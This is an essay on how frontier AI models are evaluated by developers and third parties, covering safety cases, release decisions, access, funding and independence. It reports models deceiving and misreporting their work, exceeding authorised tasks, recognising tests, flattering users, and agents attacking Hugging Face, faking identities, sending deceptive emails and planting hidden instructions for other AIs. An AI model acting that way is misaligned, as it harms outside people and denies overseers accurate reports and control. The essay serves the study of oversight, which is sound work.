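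In the capability assessment, the developer tests whether the model crosses a threshold. One approach is to have experts identify the bottlenecks that would stop most people from making a biological weapon, such as difficult laboratory procedures, and have testers check whether the model can get a user past them. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer moves on to the mitigation assessment. It adds safeguards, tests whether they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable in the setting where people will use the model.

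In a letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends that evaluators often consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is sensible when a model only repeats what is in a textbook. But if every developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest releases, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total risk keeps growing.

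OpenAI went through both stages with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August, after internal tests, the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that a model at the Critical level, with the right tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without a human guiding each step. OpenAI had not established whether Astra could do this. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and in early September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

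To strengthen the safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. It also reran the jailbreaks testers had found in earlier rounds and launched new automated attacks. The new attacks are a better test of the safeguards, since engineers may have trained the model to resist the old ones.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that links a test score to the conclusion that a risk is acceptable, since the score alone doesn't establish this. It states a specific claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the conditions under which it holds.

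Suppose the release committee for the imaginary model wants to claim that releasing it would not seriously help anyone break into a defended network. The model solves 65% of the security tasks, so the committee can't simply argue that it lacks the skill. Its argument might go like this:

1. The model could help an attacker find flaws in programs.
2. An attacker who uses the company's product has to get past its filters.
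3. Testers tried to get past the filters 300 times and never succeeded.
4. Staff will notice and block users who keep trying.
5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable, provided that people can reach the model only through the company's product.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because 300 failed attempts don't rule out a 1% chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent, testers would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time at that rate, and an attacker who tried 100 times would get through at least once about 63% of the time. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth step, and the committee needs evidence of how quickly staff block persistent users. It also needs reason to think that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers. If the company later publishes the model's weights, the second and fourth steps fail, since users could run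 the model without the filters.

The Frontier Model Forum lists common flaws in such arguments, including treating a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it, dismissing contrary results and underestimating attackers. It also warns that the documents describe safeguards as the developer designed them, which may differ from how they work in operation.

### Tests that stopped a release

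On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The reason was how the model tended to behave. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

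According to Mint, the model had become less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two are hard to separate because the same persistence that helps an agent get round a software bug can also lead it to look for dangerous ways round a missing permission.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts capabilities before safeguards, the same order as in the two-stage process. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's main findings, including that the model is the first OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the model crossed that threshold, OpenAI applied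 stronger safeguards and closer monitoring, but still released it.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, though GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with GPT-6. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned, in a statement quoted by NPR, that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

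Developers can also stop training a model in response to an incident or a monitoring alert. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and held back a larger run until 28 August while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

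### What OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI, the update did well before its release on the company's standard sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and several were more worried about tone and style. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy.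 OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. More specifically, the tests may have shared a bias with the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the test counts the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed that.

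Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers. In hindsight that is right, but a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would also stop many good ones. It could instead test for whatever worries that person before deciding. For example, staff could pose as two users with opposite opinions, ask the model the same factual questions as each, and count how often it agrees with both.

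Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to let issues such as deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. Its decision 17 months later to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour is consistent with that promise.

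### What developers can see, and what they may prefer not to test

Developers have advantages that no outsider can fully match. They can test a model long before anyone else has it, compare its checkpoints, read its logs and change its training when they find a fault. Anthropic had an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, which let Chen and colleagues work on it, and only OpenAI could put the old GPT-4o back into ChatGPT.

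Developers also have reasons to stop looking for faults. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios noted that their different approaches to safety could put them on different release timelines. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Despite this commercial pressure, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, giving up a planned launch. Outsiders hear about a cancelled release when the company announces it, but they may never hear about a fault that the company found and judged acceptable.

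Deadline pressure can affect an evaluation even if nobody falsifies a result. A team with a week left before a launch has to decide which tests to skip, and it is easier to skip one for a problem that nobody has complained about yet. The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in a simulation, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on. Both findings can be correct, because the two organisations put the model in different situations.

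## What do third-party evaluators find out that developers do not?

A bank deciding how much freedom to give GPT-6 Astra would want UK AISI's results as well as OpenAI's. UK AISI added a different method, a role that the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls robustness. The other two roles it describes for outsiders are confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work, and supplementation, which means supplying expertise the developer lacks.

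Third-party evaluators can confirm a developer's results more or less thoroughly. For the imaginary model that solved 130 of 200 security tasks, an outsider could rerun the tasks with the same prompts and scoring, and might discover a scoring error or find that the result depends on the wording of one instruction. Reruns take time and computation, so evaluators usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a capability threshold. An outsider could also review the design without running anything, to judge whether the tasks require real attacking skill or just puzzle-solving, but that review would miss a bug in the harness. Or they could check whether the evidence supports each step of the developer's safety case.

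In the robustness role, third-party evaluators choose their own methods. METR uses its own tasks to measure how well AI agents do research on their own, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims. Others attack the safeguards as a criminal would. A conclusion is more believable if methods that share few assumptions all lead to it. But the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are trying.

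Outside experts who supplement a developer's evaluation don't necessarily check its conclusions. For example, a biologist may greatly improve a developer's test by writing questions about laboratory work, without being asked whether the developer's conclusion is right. A developer can therefore truthfully thank outside experts in its system card, the document it publishes with a model, even if none of them checked its claims.

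The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. This saves effort, but the estimate of that distance usually comes from the developer's own test. If poor elicitation made the model look weaker than it is, the model would also miss the outside test most likely to expose the problem.

Outsiders can also ask questions that the developer did not ask and compare competing developers on equal terms. An association of developers has less reason to stress these two roles. The roles the Forum describes all start from the developer's own safety claims or list of risks, and it mentions comparison across companies only as something that better standards might one day allow.

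### Designing a test and running it

An outsider who reruns the developer's 200 tasks can catch a scoring error, but she is still bound by the developer's choice to test on small programs rather than defended networks. If an outsider writes new tasks and the developer runs them, the developer still controls the settings, the number of attempts and when to stop.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo, concentrate on the design. They compare four arrangements.

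| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, secure handling of information, access to classified material | Expensive, and does little to help other evaluators grow |
| An institute together with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified material | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Freedom to experiment, several groups can repeat each other's work | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
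| The AI company | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, weaker oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing among these arrangements, though their abstract gives the number as nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent the test is, and how important it is that the test's designers want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

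Decision-makers first use the criteria to identify who can develop the test. They then ask which of those candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a bad test. For example, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government. A study of whether a model helps novices use information that is already public needs biologists but no secret information. Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups to do this study, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

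They do not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, and they acknowledge that the framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case. Its most useful observation is that designing a test can take less access than running it. An outsider can write 200 security tasks without seeing the model that will be tested on them. But to design prompts and tools that draw out a particular model's abilities, the designer has to try them on that model repeatedly.

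### What developers leave out

Developers leave some questions unasked because the answers would not help them sell their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers and outsiders report on seven such topics, from bias to the treatment of the workers who label data. It covers what developers published at the release of 186 models, along with 248 papers, leaderboards and other sources that appeared later. The abstract describes all 248 as third-party, but only 211 are entirely so. Of the rest, 17 come entirely from developers, and 20 contain a developer's results for both its own model and its rivals' models.

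Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of the seven dimensions. A report that didn't mention any evaluation got 0, and a vague statement such as "We check for X" got 1. A concrete result without an explanation of the method got 2, and an account detailed enough for a reader to understand or repeat the test got 3. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could get 1 just by naming its hardware. Two people separately scored a sample and gave identical scores 85% of the time.

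The table shows the share of release reports that scored 0, the average release score (calculated here from the study's quarterly figures), and the number of later results from outsiders.

| Dimension | Release reports with nothing | Average release score | Later results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.91 | 1,388 |
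| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.54 | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.12 | 0 |

Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outsiders. These averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of each topic. Outsiders who ignored privacy therefore did not appear in the privacy data, while developers who ignored it scored 0.

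The 186 release reports received 1,302 scores, which average about 0.56. (The published 0.77 probably includes what developers reported later.) Counting only the 429 scores above zero raises the average to about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail than developers who reported something, but by this estimate just over half of the apparent gap comes from developers reporting nothing. That is a real failing in a release report, but nobody counted how often outsiders did the same.

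Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between providers, countries and types of organisation. A developer's odds of reaching any given score were about 9 times lower than an outsider's for financial costs, and about 100 times lower for unequal performance. The gap holds in six dimensions, not all seven as they write, because there were no outside results on labour to compare with. The model also has the earlier problem of not counting cases where nothing was reported.

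The scores measure how fully someone described a test, so a full account of a badly designed bias test would earn a 3. The researchers also left out joint work between developers and evaluators such as UK AISI and METR, because it dealt with other risks, including biological weapons. The study therefore can't show who is better at testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Why reporting declined

Developers used to report more about their models' environmental impact. The average score for this reporting fell from 1.7 for the 17 models from 2022 to 0.2 for the 47 models from the first three quarters of 2025. Bias reporting fell less, from about 0.9 to 0.6, and recovered to 1.1 in the last quarter of the study, although that quarter contained only 11 models. Some of the change could come from new developers entering the data, but Meta's own bias reporting also declined. It published substantial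 bias results with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions with its most recent release in the study.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought companies reported nothing about it because they wanted to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its owner. One employee also considered sensitive content easier to measure than the other dimensions.

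The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts, and only five worked at for-profit companies, so the accounts can suggest motives but can't show how common they are. The decline in environmental reporting is better evidence that developers are choosing not to report, because many had already shown that they could. For privacy, the researchers blame a lack of reliable methods, which would hold back even a willing developer.

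### What only developers can report

Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't learn that way how many people labelled its training data, in which countries they worked, or how much they were paid. This explains the zero in the table's last row. Outsiders did publish on financial costs, but their results for Google, Anthropic and Alibaba each averaged 1.0, the score for a vague mention or for technical details from which a reader might estimate a cost.

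Outsiders can measure at most part of a model's energy use. Anyone can download an open model and measure the electricity it uses to answer questions, but only the developer knows how much went into training it. Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on environmental impact for Anthropic's nine models, all of which are closed. They found none for DeepSeek's five open models either, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Developers may also lack some of the information. According to one interviewee, some companies that rent out computers won't disclose a data centre's zip code.

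Third-party evaluators also leave gaps, because they mostly study famous models. The study found 134 third-party results on sensitive content for Alibaba's models and 127 for Google's, but only one each for models from Ant Group and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. A hospital that adopts a little-known model may find that no one, including the developer, has published the evaluation results it needs.

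### The same attack for every model

UK AISI's cyber tests illustrate how to compare models on equal terms. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

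The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the test did not show what it could do with the machinery.

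A month later, the institute had tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

GPT-5.5 therefore did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview, which partly supports the sceptics. But ten attempts each are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

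The AI Security Institute's account of its tests' limits is as useful as the scores. Neither network had defenders watching it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Giving every model the same limit can also make the best models look less capable than they are. In a separate set of shorter tasks, the AI Security Institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that results stay comparable from year to year. In the network tests, models kept improving up to 100 million tokens. The institute acknowledges that the lower limit understates the abilities of recent models in particular. But without that limit,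 the best models succeed so often on the shorter tasks that the test can no longer measure how long a task they can handle.

### When the test reached real people

A second set of cyber tests by UK AISI produced a finding the institute had not been looking for. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents using seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute had deliberately turned on live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything.

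In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test's scope. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) lists false identities on the software site GitHub, deceptive emails, and hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. In its technical report, quoted by Willison, the institute says the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no harm. It declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

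The count of 19 overstates how varied the behaviour was, since the researchers traced all the actions to "a few connected behaviors". Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from one, but this split is hard to interpret without knowing how many times each model took the test. It is also unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. This matters because a model that mistakes the internet for part of a puzzle needs a different fix from one that knowingly deceives a stranger.

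UK AISI learned this because it tested the models in conditions closer to real use than a sealed simulation. That choice also put people at risk who had never agreed to take part. An outside evaluator can cause harm just as a developer can, and it needs to monitor its agents in the same way. A developer could also have made the same finding, since OpenAI could have given GPT-5.6 Sol the same challenge.

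### Developers testing each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, and they published the results that August. Each company was an outsider to the models it tested, but both were developers with largely the same commercial interests. Each used tests it had built for its own models and relaxed some of its models' safeguards for the other's tests.

Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. It also found some sycophancy in every model it tested, including its own, except o3. This filled a gap, since OpenAI's release tests that April had left out sycophancy. OpenAI gave Anthropic's models factual questions designed to catch invented answers. Those models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini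 refused far less often and got more wrong.

Whether refusing or guessing is worse depends on the user. A lawyer checking a citation would rather hear "I don't know", but someone brainstorming shop names might prefer a guess. A developer that counts only wrong answers or only refusals could miss this trade-off in its own models. Comparing them with a rival's model that fails in the opposite way makes the trade-off obvious.

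A rival developer has the staff and equipment for such tests and a reason to look hard for faults. It also has reasons to be lenient, because its own system will be tested next time and it may want the exchange to continue. Two companies that build similar products by similar methods may also overlook the same things, and neither would be an obvious choice to investigate what data labellers earn.

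### Investigating after an incident

Investigating an incident raises different questions from running a test, because investigators have to reconstruct what the systems did. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cyber evaluation, were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, then investigated, including six days on site, and published their findings on 26 August alongside OpenAI's report.

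METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. Securing the answer key would therefore do little to stop such agents.

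The investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis because there were so many messages. Reading 70,000 in six days, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take about 24 people and leave them no time to think about what they had read. But an AI agent that summarises messages can miss a pattern or misread a joke, and if it resembles the agents under investigation, it may find their reasoning more natural than a person would. People can catch frequent errors by checking a sample of its work, but they could easily miss one crucial message among 70,000.

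### Watching one long task closely

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend another way to find what scores leave out. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world. They may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read its logs closely instead of relying on a score. No single feature is essential, so a test in which an agent plays a computer game for weeks can qualify even though the game is not in the real world.

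The argument for the method is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, so scores can exceed actual ability. But an agent may also fail a task it could otherwise do because a puzzle meant to keep out bots blocks it. An evaluator can easily remove such obstacles by hand in one task, but doing so across hundreds is impractical.

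For their first trial, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the result. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once through the agent's own fault, when it lost track of where its login details were. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

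The logs contained details that a pass mark would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one. Later, without being asked, it found a way to check for Apple's reply that cut its costs from $35 to $3 an hour. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so the approval was weak evidence of quality.

Kapoor and colleagues claim that such trials give early warning of abilities that may soon be common. They told Apple about their trial four weeks before publishing, because cheap automatic submissions could flood the store with spam. They don't claim that the method can rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. One success also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. They think they may have encouraged the agent to make up the phone number by telling it that it was in an evaluation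 and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

Developers also run open-world evaluations. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 having a team of Claude agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Kapoor and colleagues write that independent evaluations often find things that developers' internal testers miss, but they cite no evidence for this. Their own trial found that Opus 4.6 sometimes invents details on forms, but this doesn't support the claim because nobody checked whether Anthropic already knew. Other outside findings have the same gap, because usually only the developer can say what it already knew.

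### Do outsiders know too little and come too late?

Third-party evaluators know less than developers about the labour conditions and training costs behind a model, and skill cannot make up for the missing records. They also sometimes test a model only after customers depend on it. UK AISI's runs with live internet access, for example, took place in late July, weeks after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

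UK AISI describes its April tests of Mythos Preview as pre-deployment, which makes them a counterexample. But a developer that arranges only pre-release tests misses whatever changes later. By May, a newer version of the same model was completing a network attack that the earlier one had failed, so anyone relying on the April result would have underestimated the newer version.

Developers can be late to publish results too. OpenAI published no report when it released GPT-3.5 through its programming interface, and Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI's first fairness results for the model appeared a year and a half later. A developer is also not always the first to know what its own systems are doing. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents.

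Third-party evaluators can also benefit from having less information than the developer. Testers without the user ratings that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o would have had to measure flattery some other way. But this helps only evaluators who have access to the model. UK AISI could test Mythos Preview early because it had the model before release, and METR and Redwood could study the agents' messages because they had six days on site.

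## What access and independence do third-party evaluators need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to check. The table lists the main kinds of access from least to most extensive, using as an example the imaginary model that solved 130 of 200 security tasks and refused another 20.

| Access | A claim the evaluator can test | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
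| Public interface | The product refuses requests for working attacks | Whether the model could have produced them |
| Model with some safeguards off | The model can't solve the 20 tasks it refused | Whether it held back because it recognised a test |
| Internal checkpoints and written reasoning | The model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | What in its training produced the behaviour |
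| Training data and logs | The 200 tasks weren't in the training data, and the model hasn't attacked anything during internal use | Whether staff knew of a fault and left it out of the report |
| Staff and internal documents | The company followed its own release rules | Anything that nobody wrote down or will talk about |

A customer's account is enough to test claims about the product people use, such as whether a chatbot flatters them. But the developer can replace the model behind the account at any time, so a second researcher may be unable to reproduce the result.

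Access to earlier versions of a model helps evaluators understand what the last stages of training changed. If an early checkpoint can plan a cyberattack and the release candidate declines to, the release candidate may still have the ability, and a determined user may find it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports that it gave outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates this practice to the launch of GPT-4.

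For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, which can show whether a model suspects it is being tested. METR assessed the companies at a point in time instead of waiting for a release, so it could cover models that no customer had used.

Logs record what models did when nobody was testing them, but serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 working sessions. An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one example, and she would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. These figures assume she draws the sample herself. If the developer picks the sessions, finding nothing proves very little. Sessions flagged by the developer's monitor will contain more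 misbehaviour, but an evaluator can't use them to find what the monitor missed.

Documents and interviews can reveal what a company left out of its public account. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. An outsider who has the internal review can check whether the final report dealt with the internal team's objections.

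One assessment may need several levels of access. Apollo Research plans to test four claims, quoted by the blogger thezvi from OpenAI's announcement, about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo needs training data and records of rewards to test whether training rewarded such behaviour. It needs the models and enough computing power to test whether a strong attempt to provoke the behaviour can succeed, and logs to test whether models have tried it during internal use. To test whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind the behaviour, Apollo needs access to that reasoning and to the monitors that read it.

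### Levels of assurance and minimum conditions

An evaluator with extensive access may still see only what the developer wants to show. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, therefore sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. The lowest, AAL-1, covers time-limited audits of a system. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous checking that would be reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

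An auditor has to work very differently if the audit must hold up against a company that tries to deceive her. By reading the documents the company gives her, she can catch an honest mistake, such as a score that doesn't match the log. To catch a deliberate omission, she would have to get records from the company's systems herself and check that nobody had altered them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will rely on AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If several evaluators do the same, readers can compare an assessment in which the developer chose every transcript with one in which the evaluator chose them.

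### Testing without a contract

Many people who find faults in AI systems have no agreement with the developer. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, but testing safeguards requires such attempts. The developer could close testers' accounts, and testers may also fear a lawsuit under anti-hacking or copyright law.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. For example, the commitments would protect a researcher who finds a phrase that defeats a chatbot's filters, reports it privately and waits for a repair before publishing, but not someone who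 sells the phrase.

A safe harbour gives little security to a researcher whose findings embarrass the developer if the developer also decides what counts as good faith. The promise binds only the developer, so it wouldn't help a researcher whose test agent damaged somebody else's server. It also gives no extra access, so most levels of access remain unavailable to the researcher.

### Who pays

Even with full access, an evaluator can be independent of a developer in one respect and dependent in another.

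Money is the most familiar concern. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years, but METR is clearly no longer short of donors. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

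METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. It still depends on developers, because it can't assess an unreleased model if the developer stops sharing it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same worry about paid auditors, asking CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report.

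In September 2026, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and directly fund their work because of its "importance and urgency". It added that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A developer would pay into a pooled fund without choosing who received the money, so it couldn't punish a critical evaluator by cancelling a contract. It could still refuse access unless a licence or law required it.

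### Who picks the people and the question

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Each Transluce employee who will work on site at OpenAI also needs the company's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

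Some vetting is reasonable, since an evaluator working inside a developer can learn information that is very valuable to rivals and criminals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which limit what METR's own staff know about developers' secrets. But a developer that can reject a candidate for security reasons could also use that power to keep out a persistent critic. Readers could more easily judge whether this had happened if evaluators published how many candidates a developer had rejected and the reasons it gave.

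The choice of question matters at least as much. In its upcoming assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can keep revising its searches and experiments. But it could do excellent work there and still miss a fault that another model developed in a different run.

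### Who may redact and publish

METR's study of research at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can be free to publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outsiders with only the public version could not have done. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

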